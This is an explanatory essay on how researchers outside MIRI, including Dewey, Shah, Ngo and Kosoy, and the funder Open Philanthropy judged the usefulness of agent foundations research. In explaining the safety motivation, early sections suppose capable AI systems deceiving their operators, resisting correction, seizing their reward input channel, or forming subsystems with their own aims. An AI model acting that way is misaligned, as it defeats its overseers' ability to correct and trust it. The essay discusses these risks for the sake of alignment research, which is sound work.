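# How alignment researchers outside MIRI judged the usefulness of agent foundations

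## What agent foundations is and why MIRI thought it would help

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about would ideally reason and make decisions. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first groups to argue at length that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The work was based there for about ten years. In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024).

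Agent foundations is a response to the alignment problem, the challenge of getting a highly capable AI system to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. MIRI considers this hard because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to deceive its operators and resist correction.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying good goals, and making the agent accept correction when the first attempt is flawed, which they called corrigibility. They named the first challenge highly reliable agent design (HRAD). It is the largest part of their agenda because it offered the most questions that researchers could start on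 immediately. It is also the part that outsiders later argued about.

### What the theory would describe

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, described HRAD as an attempt to give a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying account of how an agent should reason and make decisions. He listed epistemology, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection as its four topics. Together, solutions in these areas would describe a whole AI system that reasons and acts in pursuit of a goal, without regard to how much computing power it would need.

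Epistemology here means a theory of learning that applies to a learner inside the environment it is learning about. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, the learner is outside the environment, receives one bit at a time, and predicts the next by considering every computable environment and giving more weight to simpler ones. If the learner is a program in the environment, the only possible environments are those that contain that program. Soares and Fallenstein could not say which environments those are, or what makes one simpler than another.

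Decision theory is the study of which of an agent's available actions is best. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agent and its copy will make the same move, so the agent does better by cooperating. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed when comparing the agent's options, so it recommends betrayal.

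Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already believes but take too much computation to work out. An observer might know every lever and pulley of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so it cannot model this uncertainty.

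Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. A program that designs a smarter successor cannot check the design by predicting everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It might instead try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that a successor that reasons the same way is therefore sound too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument, because a consistent formal system strong enough to include basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a successor relying on the same system is sound.

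The closest thing to a finished theory of this kind is AIXI, an uncomputable mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be generating what it has seen, gives a program ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected reward under those weights.

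AIXI leaves the agent out of the world it models. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it never appears in any of them and cannot represent the possibility that something there might copy or rewrite it. Its reward is also just another input. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an agent that excelled at maximizing this reward would probably find a way to seize control of its input channel, whatever the reward was meant to represent.

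In 2018 MIRI restated these problems under the heading of embedded agency. The written survey, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy is playing real life. She has no controller, and she is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and correct hypothesis about it. She can also change herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

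Each of Emmy's difficulties suggests a field of study. Decision theory is unchanged. Embedded world-models includes logical uncertainty and the other problems of representing the world within a small part of it. Robust delegation covers Vingean reflection and corrigibility, or how an agent could build a smarter successor that still serves the original purpose. Subsystem alignment, the main addition, concerns the possibility that an agent searching a rich enough space of solutions will find one that is itself searching for something, with its own aims.

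The five-and-ten problem, a puzzle from the survey, illustrates the work. An agent that cares only about money and knows its own source code can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof that taking the five would bring it more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent, given enough time, can prove this about itself. But by Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five dollars,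 even though it could have had ten.

The logic is valid, but the agent lacks a sound way to work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. Probability doesn't easily solve this either. Calculating the expected value of an action, given that the agent takes it, involves dividing by the probability that the agent takes it, which is zero for an action the agent knows it will not take.

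### The case for theory first

This work's connection to safety is not obvious. MIRI's purpose was to understand agency, not to build a pure example of an agent, and nobody there expected a real AI system to search for proofs about banknotes.

Soares and Fallenstein explained the connection with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from a position, whereas each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to say why anyone should trust a practical shortcut. MIRI wanted to do the same for general intelligence, first by stating what problem the system is solving and later, once real designs existed, by explaining why a particular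 system should be expected to solve it.

MIRI's researchers argued that testing could not replace theory, because a powerful search finds solutions that its designers did not imagine. They cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillator turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

Dewey had trouble getting the argument into a crisp form. He and his colleagues spent over a hundred hours on more detailed versions, found that these neither captured MIRI's views nor persuaded anyone at Open Philanthropy, and fell back on a simple one:

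1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. The way to safe advanced AI is therefore to understand deeply what one is building, starting with that description.

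This argument rests on general ignorance, not on a link between, say, logical uncertainty and any particular accident. It relies on the possibility of problems nobody has thought of yet, and on the record of basic science, where people who were merely bothered by the lack of an explanation (Dewey's examples include Maxwell, Einstein and Turing) made discoveries of great practical use.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted the outline but restated the third premise to say that many mistakes that look small early in the design make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared such mistakes to a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing its length at the front. The choice seemed minor at the time, but programs that run past the end of their text have been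 a major source of security holes ever since.

He also did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be bug-free or proven safe. If a design had a serious flaw, the most likely result was that the system would not work. Another likely result was a system so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. If asked how a careful project would fail, MIRI would first say that the team might be unable to build the system at all, or might see that it was misaligned but be unable to work out a fix in any reasonable time.

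Soares also wanted less emphasis on unknown dangers. MIRI had foreseeable ones in mind, such as a system that learns to mislead its programmers, or one whose objective matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows stronger. He expected progress on HRAD to help with many of these dangers at once, and did not link each research problem to a specific failure.

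These amendments make the case for HRAD less dramatic and in one way harder to judge. Almost any gain in understanding would be worth having if any slip could end in catastrophe, but if the main danger is that a team gets stuck, the value of HRAD depends on whether it would help the team make progress.

MIRI's researchers expected the first really powerful AI systems to be good consequentialists, meaning systems that choose actions for the outcomes they predict those actions will bring about. They also worried that a system's most capable reasoning might develop in a part its designers did not understand, and come with an arbitrary goal. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, understood its tree search and training procedure, but not how its neural network assessed moves internally. HRAD was meant to let designers put the reasoning where they could see it. Soares added that he did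 not think people needed the theory to build a powerful AI. If they did, he would have worried less, since nobody could then reach the dangerous stage without it.

### Four routes to usefulness

MIRI's supporters meant different things when they said this research would help. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separated four arguments that people had conflated in years of online discussion.

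The most modest is incidental utility. HRAD teaches us something relevant to safety, and its defenders need not show that it beats other research. Wei Dai, whose "updateless" decision theory MIRI took up, argued in this spirit that decision theory helps people see how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might go wrong. (Dai nevertheless gave up working on decision theory himself, partly for fear that it would speed up AI development.)

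The argument for deconfusion is a much larger claim, that people are currently so confused about agency, counterfactuals and similar concepts that alignment is hopeless until the confusion is resolved. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared the situation to planning a moon rocket without calculus or Newtonian physics. The work would succeed if it enabled people to think clearly about the subject, even if it didn't produce a set of equations. Most of what MIRI's staff wrote in defence of their work, including Soares's remarks, is a version of this argument.

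The hope behind precise specification is for a theory of rationality with equations exact enough that engineers could use them to build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Prediction is more ambitious. It requires a theory that people could use to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim express the difference with logical quantifiers. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict system x in a satisfying way. Precise specification needs a theory on which P(x) holds for some advanced system x, while prediction needs one on which it holds for every x. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was promising it. John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, did support it. He had in mind something like statistical mechanics, which in principle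 adds nothing to the underlying physics, but without which we could predict very little of interest.

Leaving aside incidental utility, which makes no claim to priority, the case has this logical shape:

Research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) should come first if other safety research is unpromising and at least one of the following is true: an imprecise theory would help, a precise theory exists and would help, or there is a theory that can predict the behavior of arbitrary agents.

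The debate was hard to settle because the case for HRAD consisted of alternative arguments, and an objection to one did not necessarily answer the others. Someone who is sure that rationality has no precise theory can reject the arguments from precise specification and prediction, but has not answered the argument from deconfusion. Someone who expects other research to succeed can deny that HRAD should be the top priority and still be glad that somebody is doing it. A critic who commented on Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), the post behind the paper, strongly favoured deconfusion but doubted that precise technical work was the way to achieve it, and wanted more cognitive science and less logic.

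Supporters' views could be just as hard to classify. Abram Demski expected people to one day build agents from the ground up, which is the hope behind precise specification. He also wrote, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", and said his own confusion was the reason for doing the work.

### The outside judges

Four people did most to shape the argument from outside MIRI. Dewey had to decide whether Open Philanthropy should fund the research. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, focused on how many layers lie between a theory of rationality and a working machine. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, coined the phrase "realism about rationality" that year for the view that intelligence has a simple, precise theory, as momentum does. Paul Christiano later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. According to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, a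 training programme for safety researchers, he now directs the Alignment Research Center and advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some of these researchers were outside MIRI only in a loose sense. Christiano began by working on the same kind of problems as MIRI. He was the first author of a 2013 paper on defining truth in probabilistic logic, and Ngo's *What Just Happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment* (2026) reports that a logic professor described the result to Ngo as groundbreaking. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda cites Christiano's work among the existing attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences. Christiano then moved towards machine learning and what he called prosaic AI alignment, which means making safe the kind of AI that people might build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo has since moved partway in the other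 direction, and in *What Just Happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) he hopes to apply agent foundations to prosaic systems.

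## Can there be a precise theory of rationality?

In 2018 Ngo traced his doubts about agent foundations to a disagreement over what kind of thing intelligence is. He compared it with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. A full account would have to describe the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be more like momentum than fitness.

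Someone with this mindset will naturally think that there is an ideal decision theory, that an advanced AI will very likely be an agent, that a given body of evidence supports one correct degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they lead to no harm. Ngo did not say that these ideas were all false. He was generally optimistic about using mathematics to describe things, but less optimistic about using it to describe thought, because human and animal minds are messy and so are neural networks, the closest replica anyone has built. People's ability to cope with problems that evolution never prepared them for need not mean that thought follows some simple principle, since animals can also thrive in unfamiliar places and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple equation.

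The essay grew out of an argument Ngo had with a friend about morality. The friend thought that if someone greatly scaled up Ngo's intelligence, any contradiction in his moral preferences would break his thought processes. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still be a jumble of parts, and that there might be no canonical way to scale him up.

Demski thought Ngo had misdescribed the other side. He said that he and MIRI saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum, but he did not think the difference mattered much. Biologists treat fitness as a very important subject without worrying about exactly how real it is. In Demski's version of the analogy, MIRI was urging biologists to notice the similarities between animals and discover evolution, while the critics replied that biologists didn't need to know about evolution.

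Shah thought this confused fitness with evolution. The theory of natural selection, together with genetics, makes precise predictions, and he agreed that it had been influential. But he doubted that a better understanding of what makes particular animals fit had been of much use to anyone. In his own analogy, a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, however fascinating fitness may be. When someone offered antibiotic resistance as a practical use of evolutionary thinking, Shah called the example plausible but suspected that doctors would have worked out resistance anyway, though more slowly and after more deaths.

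Demski attributed the shortage of applications to timescales. Astronomy is very exact but has far fewer industrial uses than medicine, which is messy. He thought the question should be whether a theory of rationality is relevant to building intelligent machines, not whether similarly abstract theories usually prove useful.

Daniel Filan, a researcher who had interned at MIRI but did not work there, later concluded that the participants had partly been arguing about the meaning of a word. Shah took the denial of realism to mean that a theory of rationality could be only about as exact as the theory of liberalism. Demski took it to mean about as exact as population genetics, which has theorems and makes good predictions. If a theory of rationality can be that exact, then saying that rationality is "more like fitness" than momentum is hardly an objection to MIRI. Some researchers did hold the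 realist views Ngo described. Filan said that he fell naturally into the way of thinking the essay named, and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher with her own mathematical programme, thought that at least some aspects of rationality were more like momentum.

### Does perfect rationality make sense?

Ngo accepted much of Demski's criticism, and by 2020 he preferred a restatement of his view he had written in reply. It distinguishes knowing how something functions from knowing its nature. Physicists learned how electricity functions by relating voltage, current and resistance, before they knew that an electric current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions. He now thought MIRI was trying to understand the nature of intelligence, and he agreed that such a theory might exist. He expected it to make little sense in the limit of perfect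 rationality, where he thought MIRI mostly looked for it.

Einstein made progress by imagining motion at extreme speeds. Ngo asked whether the same method would have worked for evolution. A biologist who tried it with fitness would imagine organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children, and Ngo doubted that this would have led anyone to natural selection. The idea of fitness is useful, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything. He suspected the same of perfect rationality, and recommended studying actual intelligence first.

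Demski thought this got the direction of MIRI's work backwards. In his view, agent foundations researchers had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to break it down until it fitted inside the physical world. His best example was logical induction, an algorithm that MIRI researchers published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. Its central guarantee is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against those probabilities while risking only a limited sum. Ngo had classed logical induction under perfect rationality, but Demski thought its main contribution was to make rationality more bounded, because the older ideal required a reasoner to know every consequence of its beliefs at once.

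Ngo liked the point but still doubted the strategy of starting with an ideal and making it more realistic. If the ideal is incoherent, a more realistic version may be no better. He said that if AIXI is not useful to study, then AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, probably isn't either, though he added that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski didn't defend AIXItl, which he compared to stuffing an uncomputable peg into a computable hole. Logical induction had solved new problems in becoming computable, though he admitted that it needs massive computing power. It is good evidence that researchers can weaken the ideal and still have an exact theory, but it is far from a theory of any reasoner that would be practical to run.

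### Shah's argument from layers

Shah cared more about what people could build on a theory of rationality than about whether rationality was real. He agreed that researchers could learn more about ideal agents, and somewhat agreed that this would help people build AI systems they understood better. But he did not expect this to happen in time to affect real systems.

Shah based his view on how groups build complicated things. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can expect the correct sum without thinking about how the machine stores numbers. In C, the programmer has to remember that a large sum may overflow the space available for it, so the Python abstraction is less "leaky". People can stack many such abstractions. A search engine ultimately runs on logic gates, though nobody could explain one by talking only about gates. Shah thought that this worked because each layer gives extremely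 precise and accurate predictions. With a vaguer theory, people can draw conclusions about things directly related to it, but not about things much further removed.

His argument against MIRI's research has three premises:

1. People can use an imprecise theory to build things one level above it, but can hardly use it to build things two or more levels above.
2. Real advanced AI systems are at least two levels above the theories that MIRI works on.
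3. MIRI's theories will remain imprecise.

The levels run from MIRI's theory to machine learning, and then to advanced AI. Shah conceded that these are not exactly layers of abstraction, but thought the same principle applied. He had weak confidence in all of this.

Precision matters more as the layers add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a design has three layers that fail independently, and it works only if all three do. If each layer works with probability 0.8, the design works with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If each works with probability 0.99, the result is about 0.970. With only one layer, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.99, and the cruder theory might well be worth having.

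This is also why Shah could be optimistic about conceptual work on the safety of machine learning, even though it is no more exact than MIRI's. That work is directly about the systems people build, so a single imprecise layer may be enough. He valued some deconfusion for the same reason. He thought it was important that people had stopped believing anyone could simply unplug a dangerous AI, since that confusion was about AI safety itself. It seemed to him that current HRAD work dealt with matters further from AI safety.

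Shah also edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, and drafted its summary of Rice's 2020 post on the case for HRAD. In the draft, he listed his own position among the critics'. He thought a precise mathematical theory was pretty unlikely. He thought an imprecise one might help people understand reasoning better, but was less likely to yield important conclusions about aligning the systems people were actually building.

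### How well the premises hold up

Filan doubted that imprecise theories are so hard to build on. Theories of how to run a company are "fake" by the standards of physics, but he recalled evidence that management advice significantly raises the productivity of firms in developing countries. He also cited the American founders, who argued at length about how a state could secure liberty and then built a government on their conclusions. Shah agreed that such cases would show that a theory is worth developing, but he counted them as things built one level above the theory.

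That reply preserves the premise but makes it harder to test, because nobody had given a rule for counting levels. Filan's next point did not depend on the count. Transistors sometimes fail, so the simple theory of logic gates is slightly false, but computers work because engineers design the higher layers to tolerate some failures below. A theory with error bars can therefore support more than its accuracy alone suggests. To extend the illustration, suppose each layer contains three independent copies of the 0.8 component and follows the majority. The layer now works with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and three such layers work together with probability about 0.72, up from 0.51.

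The gain depends on the copies not failing together, and on the engineer knowing roughly how often they fail. A commenter on Rice's post drew a similar lesson from economics. Economists keep using a model of rational agents that they know is wrong because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. They cannot do this for the more realistic findings of behavioural economics. On this account, people can build on a theory once they can measure its errors, even if the errors are large. Shah would have been surprised to see useful error bounds on a theory of embedded rationality. As far as he knew, even theories about why deep learning generalises to new data lacked tight bounds outside special cases that did not include deep learning's main successes.

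Filan also questioned how far MIRI's theories are from real systems. He pointed out that some of the layers lie below the theory rather than above it. To use a logical inductor in practice, someone would have to approximate it with a learning algorithm, which runs on numerical software, which runs on hardware. Engineers understand most of those layers well. Filan made an exception for machine learning, and Shah replied that it was basically the only layer he was worried about. If MIRI hoped to do without machine learning, Shah would ask when its theory would account for computational complexity.

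Demski thought that confidence in a system can come from an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, without requiring a series of accurate predictions that build on one another. Engineers in computer security look for such an argument. They don't need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relies on one is less likely to be secure. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system that someone actually builds. If the theory is imprecise and the system is a level or more away from it, the assumptions are hard even to state, and it is nearly impossible to be very confident in them. Demski's standard is the right one for safety, but meeting it still requires connecting the theory to the actual system.

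Kosoy made the fullest case that the theory itself could be exact. She argued that mathematics has worked for other fuzzy concepts, such as demand or the atom, and that the messiness of a particular brain does not rule out a simple account of intelligence in general, just as Africa's irregular coastline does not rule out a simple physics of planets. She expected the theory to relate to AI engineering as complexity theory relates to algorithm design. Knowing how hard a class of problems is shows a programmer which guarantees are possible, though not which method is best in practice.

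She compared safety to cryptography. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, and in the 1960s a sceptic could have called the subject too messy to theorise about. Cryptographers have since shown that the security of many protocols follows from a small number of connected conjectures. They have not proved the conjectures, but they have a lot of evidence for some of them, and confidence in the protocols has risen immensely.

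Ngo replied that mathematical models of evolution are true but "don't help you build better birds". He feared that an abstract theory of intelligence would only yield conclusions like "agents with more computing power do better in new environments". Kosoy thought birds were a misleading example because they are badly designed systems that already exist. She argued that people building a car from scratch benefit greatly from mechanics and thermodynamics, especially if the car would explode too rarely for testing to reveal the fault. Another commenter objected that algorithms get more complicated as they get better. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps, and the methods that reduce this to n^2.8 and then n^2.4 are each harder to describe than the last. Kosoy replied that even if the best programs were ugly, a theory could still define intelligence and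 predict how it depends on a program's length and available computation.

Cryptography shows that a subject can look too messy for an exact theory and later get one. But cryptographers choose the protocols they analyse, and can discard any they can't prove secure. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect an exact theory for AI systems that people design to fit it, but much less reason to expect one for whatever systems training produces.

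Kosoy's plans allowed for this to some extent. Her preferred outcome was a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or solid evidence that the algorithm meets the definition. Failing that, she would accept a provably aligned but impractical algorithm and informal reasons to think that a practical one resembles it. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD because they were directly about the AI system that people would eventually build. He could see HRAD contributing to them only indirectly. Kosoy saw some connections. For instance, she thought human values were probably "embedded" to some extent, so a theory of alignment would need an account of embedded agency.

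### The 2025 dispute and Ngo's change of mind

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that he wanted to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by almost exclusively mathematical means. He distinguished this from science, which tries to explain observations, and from mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. He found it hard to think how experiments would be relevant, because powerful agents did not exist and he did not think existing AI models displayed what he was trying to understand. As a precedent, he offered computer science, where people invented languages capable of expressing any computation before they had built machines that could run them.

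A self-described outsider to AI safety, whose account is now anonymous, wrote the most prominent response, which was longer than the post. The critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a million similar-looking ones fail, and that only experiments can tell them apart. The critic considered stories about elegant mathematics that later proved useful misleading, because nobody tells stories about the mathematics that didn't. The critic also thought Altair had plenty to experiment on, since humans are somewhat agentic, and so are current AI models, which are cheap to query. If a theory of agency applied to neither, there would be little reason to trust it on the first really powerful systems. Computation may also be rare among intuitive ideas in having a neat formal theory, in which case the comparison with computer science assumes what it is supposed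 to show.

A commenter called aysja answered with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Turing's on computation, and observed that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that the successful ideas had survived because scientists went on to test them, and that experiments are meant to weed out failures. Another commenter pointed out that Turing developed his theory of computation before his practical work on computers, whereas Altair had described him as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. This correction barely weakens Altair's argument, since it makes Turing's work an even clearer example of a theory that came before its applications, but it doesn't show that agency is a similar case.

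Altair clarified that he had not meant to rule out all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and he wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he had no such theory to test, and he thought it might take a few more years. A commenter who compared the field to string theory doubted it because it still had no such predictions. Cole Wyeth, another researcher, offered a partial exception. He had predicted that language models, without special training, would do reasonably well at approximating Solomonoff's ideal predictor from the examples in their input, and apparently they do, though he called the evidence very loose.

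The critic had quoted Ngo in support. In the earlier debate, someone compared the realists to astronomers who wrongly believed that planets move in circles, but whose successors found the right equations. Ngo replied that this approach works for planets, but that sociologists who study happiness the same way might spend a long time on elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

In September or October 2025, Ngo commented under Altair's post that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years, and that he now endorsed "something very close" to what he had called rationality realism. He thought that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He gave little argument for this in the comment, but he endorsed another commenter's description of a rich field that includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic, Darwin on evolution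 and Pascal on probability. Ngo suggested calling it the study of intelligent agency and added game theory as a central example. The commenter had meant the description as a warning against expecting one final theory of agents, so what Ngo endorsed looks more like a family of theories than a single equation.

Ngo explained more of his reasoning in 2026 in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He wrote that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that they apply at many levels, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment and vice versa. He described an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. In the five-and-ten problem, one subagent might work out the value of taking the five and another the value of taking the ten, and the agent would choose correctly only if the two reasoned about each other in the right way. He hoped that a scale-free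 theory could specify how they should do this. By Ngo's account, an organisation called Resolution offered him a post in agent foundations research in 2026, then withdrew it because it feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others.

Ngo had come to believe that intelligence has deep principles, but he still seemed not to expect that studying a perfect reasoner such as AIXI would reveal them. According to another researcher, he argued at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University that AIXI is irrelevant to understanding agency, because an agent needs subagents to cope with hard domains where it has to invent new concepts.

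## Would such a theory apply to machine learning systems?

Even an exact theory of rationality would do little for safety if it did not apply to the AI systems people build. When Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI in 2016, it had to judge whether such a theory would apply.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate because it often fitted no academic subfield and few people had the background to judge it. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. All five were HRAD work, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about programs like themselves. MIRI had written up four of them as papers. Each paper was read by two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and seven computer science professors and a graduate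 student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, so it presented that result in person to Dewey and Christiano.

Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the unfavorable reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research.

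Open Philanthropy's advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called this conclusion particularly tentative.

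The funder had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and wanted more people in the field studying how standard approaches could fail. Some of MIRI's staff had started a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which the funder thought it might come to prefer. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

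When Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, a commenter objected that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have sought similarly critical advisers for its grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked. Another commenter, who was critical of deep learning, replied that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew MIRI's work better than Christiano, since he had started out on its approach. The first commenter then named several people who knew the work, including Demski, who had not yet joined MIRI at the time of the grant.

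The objection has some merit. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's research, so a panel with more people like him might have judged it more favourably. But the advisers' judgement about deep learning is less affected by this bias, because it depended on knowing how deep learning systems work.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey put rough numbers on his doubts:

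- about 25% that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems;
- about 20% that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems in time, if they did relatively little other alignment research;
- about 75% that other research, especially what he called learning to reason from humans, was more promising;
- about 10% that HRAD would be very helpful once he allowed for that other research. He thought this was the figure that mattered for decisions.

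His figures are judgements, and he did not calculate the final 10% from the others. Multiplying the 20% by the remaining 25% chance that nothing else was more promising would give 5%, but that calculation would be wrong because HRAD could still help if something else were more promising. The 10% partly reflects his respect for MIRI's researchers. He thought it would be a mistake to go as low as 1% when thoughtful people who had worked on the problem for years were much more optimistic than he was.

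He doubted that HRAD would apply mainly because he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete, axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or prevent a problem in it. Even AIXI did not seem to have been applicable to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired their work. If HRAD was going to apply to advanced systems, he expected some of its early results to apply to current ones. He also worried that approximating the theory on a practical computer would destroy the properties that made it attractive. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or how it might fail.

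A large part of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017.

Soares thought AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalising complex hypotheses and searching a tree of possible actions. He preferred to cite Bayes on probability and Judea Pearl on causation. Bayesian arguments help machine learning researchers justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. He also thought the usefulness of Bayes and Pearl suggested that AI is the kind of problem that has a basic theory.

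A commenter gave an example from ordinary software. Programs that run several processes at once are notoriously hard to get right, because the processes can overwrite each other's data or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets engineers state requirements exactly, for example that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it. A model in temporal logic doesn't describe how fast the program runs or what its users see, but engineers who start with one find the rest of the job much easier.

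These examples show that HRAD wouldn't have to describe a whole system to be useful, but they don't show that it is useful. Bayes's theorem and temporal logic had proved useful in real systems, and Dewey objected that HRAD had not. He suggested that researchers could test HRAD by trying to use it to understand how a system like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo has to estimate the results of searches that would take too much computation to carry out in full, which is a kind of logical uncertainty.

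A 10% chance was enough for Dewey to want some of this research to continue. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference if HRAD turned out to matter. MIRI could also spend more money immediately. But he expected most of the value of his funding to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD did little to help with that. He wanted enough HRAD research for evidence about its usefulness to build up and for other AI researchers to come across it. MIRI was already about the right size for this, so he was ambivalent about funding its growth. One commenter thought that, with a 10% chance of making the difference, as many people as were available should work on HRAD.

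Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the sum it had decided against in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, and it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

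The review mostly resolved the doubt about the research's quality. After weighing the advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of its value, but was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

### Christiano's comparison

The research that Dewey thought more promising drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that matched human demonstrations or that people approved of, so a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would not need a perfect model of human judgement. Christiano argued that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He thought that a system with a roughly correct idea of what people want would ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, which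 would eventually correct its remaining mistakes.
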